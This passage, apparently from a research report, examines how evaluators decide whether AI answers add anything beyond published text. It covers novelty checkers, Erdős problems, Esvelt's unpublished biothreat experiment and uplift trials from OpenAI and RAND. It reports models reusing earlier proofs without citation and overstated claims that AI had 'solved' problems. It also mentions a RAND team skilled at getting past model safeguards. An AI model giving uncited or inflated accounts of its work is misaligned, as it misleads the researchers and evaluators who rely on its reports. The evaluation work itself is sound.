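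Si and colleagues' filter caught every disguise, but it also rejected 359 of the 380 after the original paper was removed from the pool, so its rejections were mostly due to the other papers there. ScholarEval made no false alarms because it rejected nothing. This is partly an artefact, because ScholarEval has no pass mark of its own and the researchers had to choose one. With the pass mark that worked best on the test, it caught 359 disguises but raised false alarms on 29.5% of the later-realized ideas.

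Stricter checks generally catch more copies but also reject more new ideas, and the wording of one question can greatly change how strict a check is. In one variation, Liu and colleagues asked ClaimNov's judge about each paper separately and rejected the proposal if any paper established its central claim. This caught all 380 disguised copies, but raised the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 56.8%. CoI-Agent, which requires a near-identical match, did almost as well as ClaimNov, and the difference between them is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for several proposals coming from the same paper.

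In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a missed copy would make public information look new and exaggerate what the model adds. A false alarm would make new information look public, which could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. For an automated research system, a false alarm only means discarding an idea, so a setting that suits its developers may not suit an evaluator.

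### Repeats that nobody disguised

A disguised paper is an unusual copy because it keeps all of the original's core contributions. A model that arrives at an old idea by itself may share the central point with an earlier paper but differ in everything else. Chatbot answers are probably closer to this second case.

ClaimNov did badly on proposals that repeated an earlier paper's idea. Among the 3,000 generated proposals, the researchers tested it on 407 that another model had matched to an earlier paper with the same idea, and it rejected only 18% of them. The same judge rejected 55% when it read the nearest abstracts without the claim-by-claim analysis. The labels are uncertain, and they favour the judge without the analysis because the labelling model had read the same abstracts. However, a small check by hand gave a similar result. Human annotators reviewed 15 such proposals and confirmed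 that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten matches per claim rejected one of the nine. The judge without the analysis rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six that the annotators considered new.

The annotators also examined 45 of the later-realized ideas, all supposedly new, and found that earlier papers in the pool had already done 17 of them. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were actually new. ClaimNov had accepted all 17 as new. Its false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because it rarely rejects an idea that lacks an obvious single source. Only one annotator judged each idea, so these figures are rough, but they weaken the case for treating the 97% as a general measure of accuracy.

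Splitting a proposal into claims also did not make its sources easier to find. In another test, the researchers inserted a contribution from a known paper into each of 100 ideas that were later realized. ClaimNov correctly accepted 91 of the combined proposals but ranked the source paper first for only 25. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to order documents, ranked it first for 74. ClaimNov can match only the claims it extracts, and it sometimes missed the inserted contribution or merged it with another.

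### Which papers reach the judge

A pool of 20 papers is also far smaller than the scientific literature. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the originals, ClaimNov still caught all 40 of the lightest disguises, but it caught 28 of the hardest, down from 35. A search of millions of papers could miss many more.

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which gathers papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, using keywords and passages similar to the idea. It narrows them to 100 by comparing embeddings. A language model then picks the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. GPT-4o compares the idea with these ten, guided by 15 examples labelled by experts.

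The checker agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 test ideas. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. The instructions from Si and colleagues' system, used with the same model and papers, scored 78%, which is one idea fewer. The two experts who labelled both the examples and the test ideas were the paper's first two authors, which may have favoured their own checker.

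In a separate test, the checker correctly labelled 90% of 58 ideas already known not to be new. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as the checker's overall accuracy, because a program that called every idea old would have scored 100%.

The test's more useful result came from changing how the program chose its ten papers. When the researchers ranked papers by general relevance instead of by the separate parts of the idea, the share of old ideas the program recognised fell from 90% to 14%. On average, about eight of the ten papers were the same under both rankings, so the two that differed must often have included the one showing that the idea was old. With keyword search alone, the share was 5%. In every other case, the program reported a well-documented idea as new because it had not seen the right paper.

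### Conclusions that need two papers

Even with better retrieval, ClaimNov would not recognise when a claim follows from two earlier papers combined, because no stage checks for this. It compares each claim with one earlier claim at a time, and its final judge looks for a single paper that does the same work. The coverage formula combines scores from several papers, but only by averaging how closely each one matches on its own.

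Suppose someone had given ClaimNov the fish oil hypothesis in 1985, with all of Swanson's articles in the pool. A paper on fish oil and blood viscosity and another on the blood of Raynaud's patients might each cover part of the claim, at level 3. If the other eight matches shared only the topic, coverage would be about 0.44. The judge would find no paper that proposed the treatment and would accept the idea as new. Few people would object to that, but ClaimNov has no equivalent of the obviousness test, so it would also accept the radio diagnosis as new.

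One of Liu and colleagues' worked examples shows this with a proposal taken from a real paper, on designing molecules together with a plan for making them. A reviewer had objected that an earlier paper already contained part of the method. ClaimNov found that earlier paper, rated the match at level 3 and gave the proposal a novelty score of 0.71. The judge accepted the proposal because "no single paper" proposed the same unified framework, and the closest ones did not combine all of its contributions. That verdict was reasonable for research, since the conference had also accepted the original paper, as a spotlight. But it does not show how hard the combination would have been for someone who had read the earlier papers.

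Researchers disagree about how to count such a combination. Shahid and colleagues define an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a unique way. Gupta and Pruthi used a rubric in which a document that mixes two or three earlier works can count as copied, so the same document could be novel under the first definition and plagiarised under the second. The definitions serve different purposes, since a mixture can be useful to science and still fail to credit its sources. Uplift depends on whether the reader could have made the combination alone, which neither definition measures.

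Finding several sources for one text is easier than deciding what their combination adds. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which six teams searched 100,000 articles for the sources of 200 papers. Language models had produced each paper by merging two to four scientific papers. The best system found 85% of the sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred. It used each sentence of the merged paper as a separate query. This worked better than searching with longer passages or the whole document, which are more likely than a sentence to draw on several sources.

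The organisers had made the task somewhat easier by selecting merged papers with recoverable traces of their sources. They had also chosen sources from closely related work, so the competition did not test methods on literatures as far apart as those on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Sentence-by-sentence search could in principle find papers in both of those literatures, because it does not depend on the sources resembling each other. But it produces a ranked list of papers, and someone would still have to read them and decide whether the new conclusion follows easily from them.

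## Erdős problems whose solutions were already in print

The researchers who tested ClaimNov knew which proposals were copies because they had made the copies themselves. Outside a test, nobody has a list of which answers are copies. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but other people had already published the solutions, some of them decades earlier.

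Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems in them and in letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, started a website to track which ones people had solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

### The announcement and the correction

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site that month when he noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). The problem first appeared in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so checking those works by hand would have taken a very long time.

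Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search the internet for a solution to every problem listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described GPT-5's results on X as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. It also points out that another researcher had used the phrase "found solutions", which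 can mean either locating a proof or working one out.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how AI has since solved major open problems, beginning with Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026. The October case is therefore about how people establish that an answer is new, not about what models can do.

The mistake was to treat Bloom's list as a list of unsolved problems. By December 2025, the page for an open problem carried Bloom's disclaimer that the status reflected his current belief and that he might have missed some literature. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that, in practice, "open" meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. On either reading, the label describes what somebody knows. If a panel of experts in a dangerous-capability evaluation marked an answer as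 "not publicly available", that label would also describe what the panel knew.

### How published answers get lost

Problem 1043 is about the region of the plane where a certain kind of polynomial has an absolute value of at most 1. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether the region must have a shadow of length 2 or less on some straight line. In 1961 Pommerenke described a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line, so the answer is no. He gave this answer in a brief remark between two theorems and identified the question only as "Problem 10a" of another paper. The review of his paper in MathSciNet, a database that mathematicians use to find earlier work, did not mention the remark. Most of the proof was in an older paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

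The published solution to problem 515 was hard to find because it used different vocabulary from the problem. The problem is whether a certain integral stays finite along some path, and a 1984 paper proves a more general result about subharmonic functions. That paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for the integral would probably have missed it. The radio owner in the first section could not find the manual for the same reason, though the people searching for this solution were professionals.

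GPT-5 also found a partial result on problem 750, but this time it had to add a step. The problem concerns large groups of points in a network with no links between them. A 1982 paper proved that in any selection of m points from a suitable network, nearly all can be divided into two groups with no links inside either. The larger group must then contain nearly half of the m points, which is what Erdős had asked for. The paper did not draw this conclusion, but GPT-5 did so during its search, without a separate request.

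Whether the conclusion about problem 750 was already public depends on how much a reader may add to a source. The patent rule on inherent features would make every proof already public, because every theorem necessarily follows from the axioms. The conclusion about problem 750 seems already public mainly because the missing step is short, but mathematicians have no agreed measure of how long a step must be to count as new.

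The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that GPT-5 had simply scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. This is a fair objection to Weil's post, but it understates how useful the search was. A mathematician who learns that a problem is settled can stop working on it and use the result elsewhere. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to others before he came across a 1976 solution titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

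All ten answers were already public, yet GPT-5 gave uplift to people with doctorates in the subject. The baseline was professionals with a search engine, and they had not found these solutions. This is only a rough comparison, because nobody recorded how long the earlier searches lasted or gave a second group of mathematicians the same time without the model. The ten problems were also a small part of a list of nearly 700.

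### A register of what AI contributed

Interest in the site grew quickly after October. Howlett reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki to record and classify these contributions.

The wiki sorts solutions in which people played no significant part into three categories, depending on whether anyone knew of "comparable literature". A fourth category covers searches for existing work. The counts below come from *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics. They describe the wiki as of 30 June 2026, after which its editors stopped updating it.

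| Category on the wiki | Comparable literature | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Nobody has found any | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Someone found it afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | People knew of it beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Literature search | Finding it was the task | 77 | 84 |

The "Problems" column counts each problem once per category, so its total would count problems in several categories more than once. The "Entries" column counts rows on the wiki, so a problem with two rows counts twice. Both columns include partial, incorrect and unchecked results, so neither is a count of solved problems. A further 116 problems are in a category for work in which people played a significant part, regardless of what was already in the literature.

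The first two rows give some idea of how often an answer that seems new turns out not to be. Of the 86 entries for which nobody knew of comparable literature when the AI produced its answer, 25 (29%) were later matched to such literature. This share can rise as people keep searching, and Jiang and colleagues note that entries move between categories when earlier work turns up. Contributors chose what to list, so the figure may not hold for AI solutions in general. "Comparable" literature also does not always contain the same proof.

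In both the second and third categories, the earlier work was in print before the AI produced its answer. The categories differ only in what people knew about that work. A mathematician deciding whom to credit would treat them alike, and so would a patent examiner. The difference matters more for uplift, because earlier work is of little help if nobody can find it.

### Thirteen problems at Google DeepMind

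Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a more systematic attempt. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own work and put forward 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200:

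- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the intended question, at least in part.

When the study came out in January 2026, the researchers counted five of the 13 as seemingly new solutions and eight as already in the literature. Within weeks they changed this to four and nine, because Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had recognised the solution to part of problem 935. It used the same construction as a comment he had posted on 20 November on the page for problem 367. Aletheia had not opened that page, and he wrote the comment after the model's training data ended, so the model had evidently found the construction independently. The solution still wasn't new, because the comment had been on the site for 12 days when the run began. Jiang and colleagues, whose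 survey covers work up to October 2026, still give the original figures.

This was the last of several reductions. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine, and it fell as the team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and finally published. Feng and colleagues say that every reduction was due to solutions already in the literature, and none to an error in the mathematics. They found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs, and they point out that formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a proof, cannot help with that search.

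Under the revised classification, Aletheia found published solutions to five problems. For four others, it worked out a solution that people later found already in print. One of those four, problem 397, is nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Two of the four remaining solutions covered only part of a problem. The researchers thought that none of the four would justify a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652, for example, follows immediately from a published theorem. It would pass the anticipation test, since nobody seems to have written it down, but might well fail the obviousness test. The researchers believe that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems, except possibly number 1051, and they attribute the "open" labels to obscurity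 rather than difficulty.

### Reuse without acknowledgement

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source. They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions from the papers that contained them. The logs record only what the agent looked up and wrote while working, so they cannot reveal what the model had absorbed during training.

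For problem 935, the date of van Doorn's comment practically rules out copying from it. Copying seems more likely for problem 1089, which two mathematicians had settled in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's reasoning never refers to that paper but mentions its sequel many times, and the researchers consider unacknowledged reuse very likely.

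Bubeck and colleagues include a similar account from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. After several faulty attempts, it gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of GPT-5's half. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. They knew what to look for by then, but they didn't mention Alon in their question. A model may therefore fail to name a source when asked for a proof, but find it when asked about earlier work.

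Whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out makes little immediate difference to the person who receives it, but it matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that derived Alon's proof has a better chance of answering a question that nobody has answered than one that remembered it.

### Showing that an answer is not in print

Although one document is enough to show that an answer is public, no search can prove that no such document exists. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI's solution to Erdős problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI before any human. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. This had happened to Barreto once before, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

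By then, Bloom, Tao and others had started to post failed searches as well as successful ones. Bubeck and colleagues call a reported failure a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. How strong this evidence is depends on how good the search is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 open problems have a forgotten solution in print, and that a model can find half of these. The search then fails for 90 problems, 10 of which do have a published solution, so a failed search lowers the chance that one exists from 20% to about 11%. A second search with a similar model would lower it by less if both models tend to miss the same papers.

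Experts can also miss earlier solutions. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281 in January 2026, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues report that an earlier solution was later found. It used a different argument, so GPT-5.2 Pro's proof still appears to be new. They call their own count of new solutions an upper bound, and think it plausible that people had found the remaining ones years ago but never considered them worth publishing.

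Choosing questions from unpublished work avoids some of this uncertainty. In February 2026, the First Proof project challenged AI systems with ten problems that its 11 mathematicians had solved but not yet published. They first tried the questions on language models to check that no answers were in the training data. Howlett reports that a solution to one of the problems still soon surfaced online. Martin Hairer, who had set that problem, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, and the Wayback Machine had kept a copy.

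## Testing models on a finding before it was published

In late 2024, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, ran a small experiment that used unpublished work to test models for a dangerous capability. The work was a 299-page scientific report on a biological risk, which he had co-authored and which was due out on 12 December. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes the results. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

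Esvelt knew without searching the literature that the report's full argument was not yet public, because he and his colleagues had written it. All 43 people who wrote the report and a companion article had at first doubted that the danger was real, so the conclusion was not obvious even to leading specialists.

### The design

The experiment had five parts.

1. Esvelt asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of the scenario in the report. None of them knew about the report.
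2. He randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that autumn, together with web search. The other two had web search alone. Everyone had one hour.
3. He put the questions to Sonnet himself, and to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. After 15 minutes each model summarised the conversation, and he submitted the summary as its answer.
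4. He wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, based on the report. Sonnet extracted the relevant phrases from each answer, and five separate runs of a model then scored them.
5. He graded the most relevant public article, a magazine piece from 2010, in the same way.

The last part scores public text on the same scale as the answers. Most checks in earlier sections test only whether a source contains something, but this score can show whether an article contains a third of the answer or nearly all of it.

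| What Esvelt graded | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and web search | 28.5 (mean) |
| Two biologists with web search alone | 43.5 (mean) |
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Both models are now several generations old, so these scores are a record of 2024 and not a guide to current models.

Subtracting the second row from the first gives an uplift of −15 points, but two people are far too few for a control group. If one of them had scored 30 points lower, the two means would have been equal. Esvelt reports no significant difference between the groups, and larger human studies have since made this comparison.

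The comparison with the article does not depend on those two people. On average, the biologists with Sonnet scored lower than the article itself. The article's score of 36 probably underestimates what public text had to offer. Its author was not trying to answer Esvelt's questions, and the best participant, who must have scored at least 43.5, combined the article with a Wikipedia entry. The baseline covers one source at a time, as the anticipation test in patent law does. Sonnet scored 80, which is 44 points above the article, but some of those points may have been available in other publications that nobody graded.

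### Four stages of disclosure

Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages with respect to a given unpublished threat, depending on who could learn about it from them.

| Stage | An expert who already knows of the threat | An expert who does not | A person without training | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Haiku |
| 2 | Possibly | No | No | Sonnet |
| 3 | Possibly | Possibly | No | None |
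| 4 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | None |

At stage 2 the model provides no uplift, because only someone who already knows the finding can get it from the model. Esvelt values this stage as an early warning. If a model can explain a threat to someone who knows about it, a later model may explain it to someone who doesn't, and the developer has time to add safeguards.

The warning is useful only if models pass through the stages in order and slowly enough. Esvelt says that the stages are points on a gradient, that a model may be at different stages for different threats, and that a new model could skip a stage. The study found no model at stage 3 or 4, so the upper half of the scale is conjecture. He mentions an even smaller pilot by a developer, in which another leading model also seemed to fall short of stage 3.

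### Ability or leaked knowledge

The gap between 28.5 and 80 has two main explanations. Esvelt's is that Sonnet could already reason its way to the report's conclusion, but the participants didn't get it to do so. The model often began with a mistaken claim that made the risk look small, and most participants seem to have accepted it.

Alternatively, Esvelt's knowledge may have leaked into the conversation. A radio repairer who knows that a transistor is at fault might ask a model several questions about heat and none about the loudspeaker. Those choices narrow the search even if the repairer never names the transistor. Esvelt acknowledges that his score almost certainly benefited from his ability to avoid irrelevant tangents. He also knew what the rubric rewarded. Tests of literature-based discovery have a similar weakness when the researcher enters "fish oil" as the target.

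Haiku's score of 5 is evidence that Esvelt did not give away the answer outright. If he had, the smaller model could have repeated it, but it kept giving the wrong conclusion throughout. The score doesn't rule out subtler hints, because a more capable model can make better use of them. Esvelt writes that he cannot be confident that both models received equivalent help.

The two conditions also differed in other ways. The participants submitted their own answers, while the score of 80 was for a summary written by the model. Sonnet also extracted the phrases for grading, including those from its own summary, and its own style of writing may be easier for a model to mark. Five graders reduce random variation but not an error that they all share. There was only one expert conversation with each model, so nobody knows how much the score would have varied if another author of the report had asked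 the questions.

The evidence suggests that Sonnet had enough knowledge to reach most of the report's conclusions with some help from a person who already knew them. The study does not measure how much help the person gave. Esvelt calls it a case study because it covers one topic and one hour of work, and real attackers may be more persistent. He also discloses that he co-founded the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations.

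### Later tests with less human guidance

Later tests with unpublished answers have mostly been in mathematics and physics, where publishing the answer does no harm. In several, no human questioner guided the model as it worked. In the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each the same ten problems and no further input. About 30 mathematicians then graded the anonymised solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor repairs.

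By the third round, in October, the best system had solved nine out of ten questions, according to First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A fixed question can still hint a little at its answer, because its author has chosen one with a fairly short answer, but the author cannot steer the model once it has started.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses no answer key. It contains 68 Erdős problems that were open as of August 2026, and a proof-checking program decides whether a model has settled one. The models work without human guidance and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none. This design removes both the questioner and the human grader, but the researchers concede that a problem might still have a forgotten solution in print.

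Physicists have tried another way to avoid using a model as the judge. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists and rewrote them to have numerical answers, which a computer can compare with the key. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and the model was right each time. An unpublished key is generally more likely to contain undetected errors because fewer people have checked it. Esvelt's rubric has a related limit, since it gives credit for agreeing with the report's predictions, which nobody could safely test by experiment.

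Chandra and colleagues also ran each model without internet access. Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 both times. The researchers conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many of the problems require detailed formulas from published papers. A model without web search can therefore still draw on public text. The experiment also measures what the web adds to a model, which is the reverse of what an uplift test measures.

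### Unpublished answers with published parts

An answer can be unpublished even though most of what it requires is in print. For example, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, a question about bacterial evolution. Biologists had spent years resolving the question by experiment but had not yet published their result. The system's main hypothesis matched it.

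Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the biologists had held back their results because of a pending patent, and concludes that the system could not have had access to them. This is true of the final result, but the system had been given the team's own 2023 paper on the subject, according to a New Scientist article quoted by the forum user noggin scratcher. José Penadés, one of the biologists, told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits". When the team wrote the 2023 paper, they believed in a limitation that later proved false, and the system may have found the answer because it overlooked that limitation.

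This is synthesis again, as in Swanson's work on fish oil. A test with an unpublished answer shows that the model did not copy the conclusion from a publication. It does not show how far the conclusion was from what had already been published, and that distance varies a great deal:

- Most of the physics problems fall in the middle. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its conditions, so the method was public but the result was new.
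- One question in the first round of First Proof was a close variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024.
- Tamara Kolda, who set another question in that round, found the best AI solution more efficient than her own. She then searched the literature and found its main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, include her account.

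The organisers of the second round tried to screen out such cases by giving candidate problems to several models beforehand. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Even so, three systems solved one of the remaining problems by adapting its author's earlier proof of a similar result. Several solutions repeated the proof's phrasing, in places line by line, without citing it.

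In First Proof's third round, referees scored the credit given to earlier work separately from correctness (*Third Batch*, 2026). They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A reader of the other six could easily overestimate how much the model had contributed.

### Unpublished data in a company's evaluation

Anthropic has used unpublished material in its tests for biological risk. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a data-analysis and design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Dyno had already given the task to 57 skilled people. Because the data were unpublished, the model could not have memorised them. Anthropic reports that the model's average over eight attempts was better than at least three-quarters of the people on both parts of the task, but not better than the top performer on either. Nobody did the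 task with the model's help, so the test measured the model's ability rather than uplift.

The company had experts rate how much the model's help added to public text, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 1 means a basic synthesis of published work that a junior specialist could produce, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could offer. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Unlike most of the other methods, the scale separates synthesis from search, but each rating depends on what the expert knows has been published.

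In September 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, though "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees but finds the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. On the design task, the reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate its ability.

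### A test that expires

An unpublished finding works as an answer key only until someone publishes it. Esvelt's report has been public since December 2024, so any model trained since then could score well by recalling its conclusions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents the same problem with ordinary benchmarks, where some models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input, even before the final stages of training.

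An answer can also leak before publication. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that information reached a model's developer. During preliminary tests for First Proof's first round, the organisers turned off data sharing but knew that Google would keep their queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round's preliminary tests, they used only services that promised to keep no data, so they left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

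First Proof writes new mathematics problems every few months to replace those whose answers have been published. Biologists cannot do the same for catastrophic risks because, as Esvelt notes, hardly any findings in that area demand world-class expertise, have clear criteria for a correct answer and are also safe to disclose.

He suggests that scientists with private security concerns could test new models in secure settings. He also proposes having one model hold many conversations with the new model and another, trained to recognise a particular secret threat, check the transcripts. A finding can be used in tests for longer if it stays secret, but then outsiders cannot check the answer key or find out how much of it was already published.

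## Trials that compare people using a model with people using the internet

A human uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, whereas text searches, novelty checks and tests with unpublished findings examine what the model's answers contain. Researchers set all participants the same work, but give some a model and the internet and the others only the internet. They usually assign participants at random, so the two groups should have similar knowledge on average. They don't have to establish which texts exist, because both groups can use whatever is on the internet. If the group with the model does better, the difference is an estimate of uplift.

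### The case for testing people

People who use a model rephrase their questions, correct its mistakes and ask for more detail. A test with a fixed list of questions doesn't capture these exchanges, which is one reason OpenAI gave for using human participants in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). A fixed test can also make a model look more useful than it is, because a beginner may misread a correct answer or believe a wrong one.

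*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The exercise usually ends when they succeed, and nobody checks whether a person could use the output or could have done just as well with a search engine.

Automatically marked question sets have the same gap. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score very hard to interpret. In one widely used set, the model has to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. A person could look up the correct protocol, so a model can do well on this test without adding anything to public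 text.

### Two studies from January 2024

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which was then its best model. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks in a session of up to five hours. Experts who did not know who had used the model graded the answers.

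On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, and GPT-4 did not make anyone measurably faster. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that never refused a question, while the students used the ordinary one, so the results don't show whether experts gain more than students from the same model.

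RAND, an American research organisation, studied teams instead of individuals. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 "cells" of three researchers who played attackers. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. A plan that scored 9 and 1 would get 3 instead of 5.

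The main comparison covers 12 of the cells. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two cells also had a language model, which RAND did not name. The plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points with a p-value of 0.64. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

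The other three cells all had a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, had the highest score of all, 5.24. Only four experts graded its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND found that this cell had succeeded mainly by reading academic papers carefully, and concluded that a cell's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model.

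One cell in RAND's trial reported that its model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the literature. RAND also noted that the worrying outputs it saw generally mirrored information on the internet. But saving time is a form of uplift even if every fact is already in print. With a limit of 80 hours per person, a large saving could have led to better plans. There was no sign of this in the scores, though one of the two models refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google.

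### How to read a result that is not significant

OpenAI compared its groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. With that many, a few differences are likely to look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, a difference would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

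Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake that hid a real effect. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He added that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses all come up heads only one time in 32.

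The coin comparison is weaker than it looks because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put slightly more capable experts in the GPT-4 group, that group could easily have led on every task. Marcus also points to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it. But Fisher's exact test gives those counts a one-sided p-value of about 0.17.

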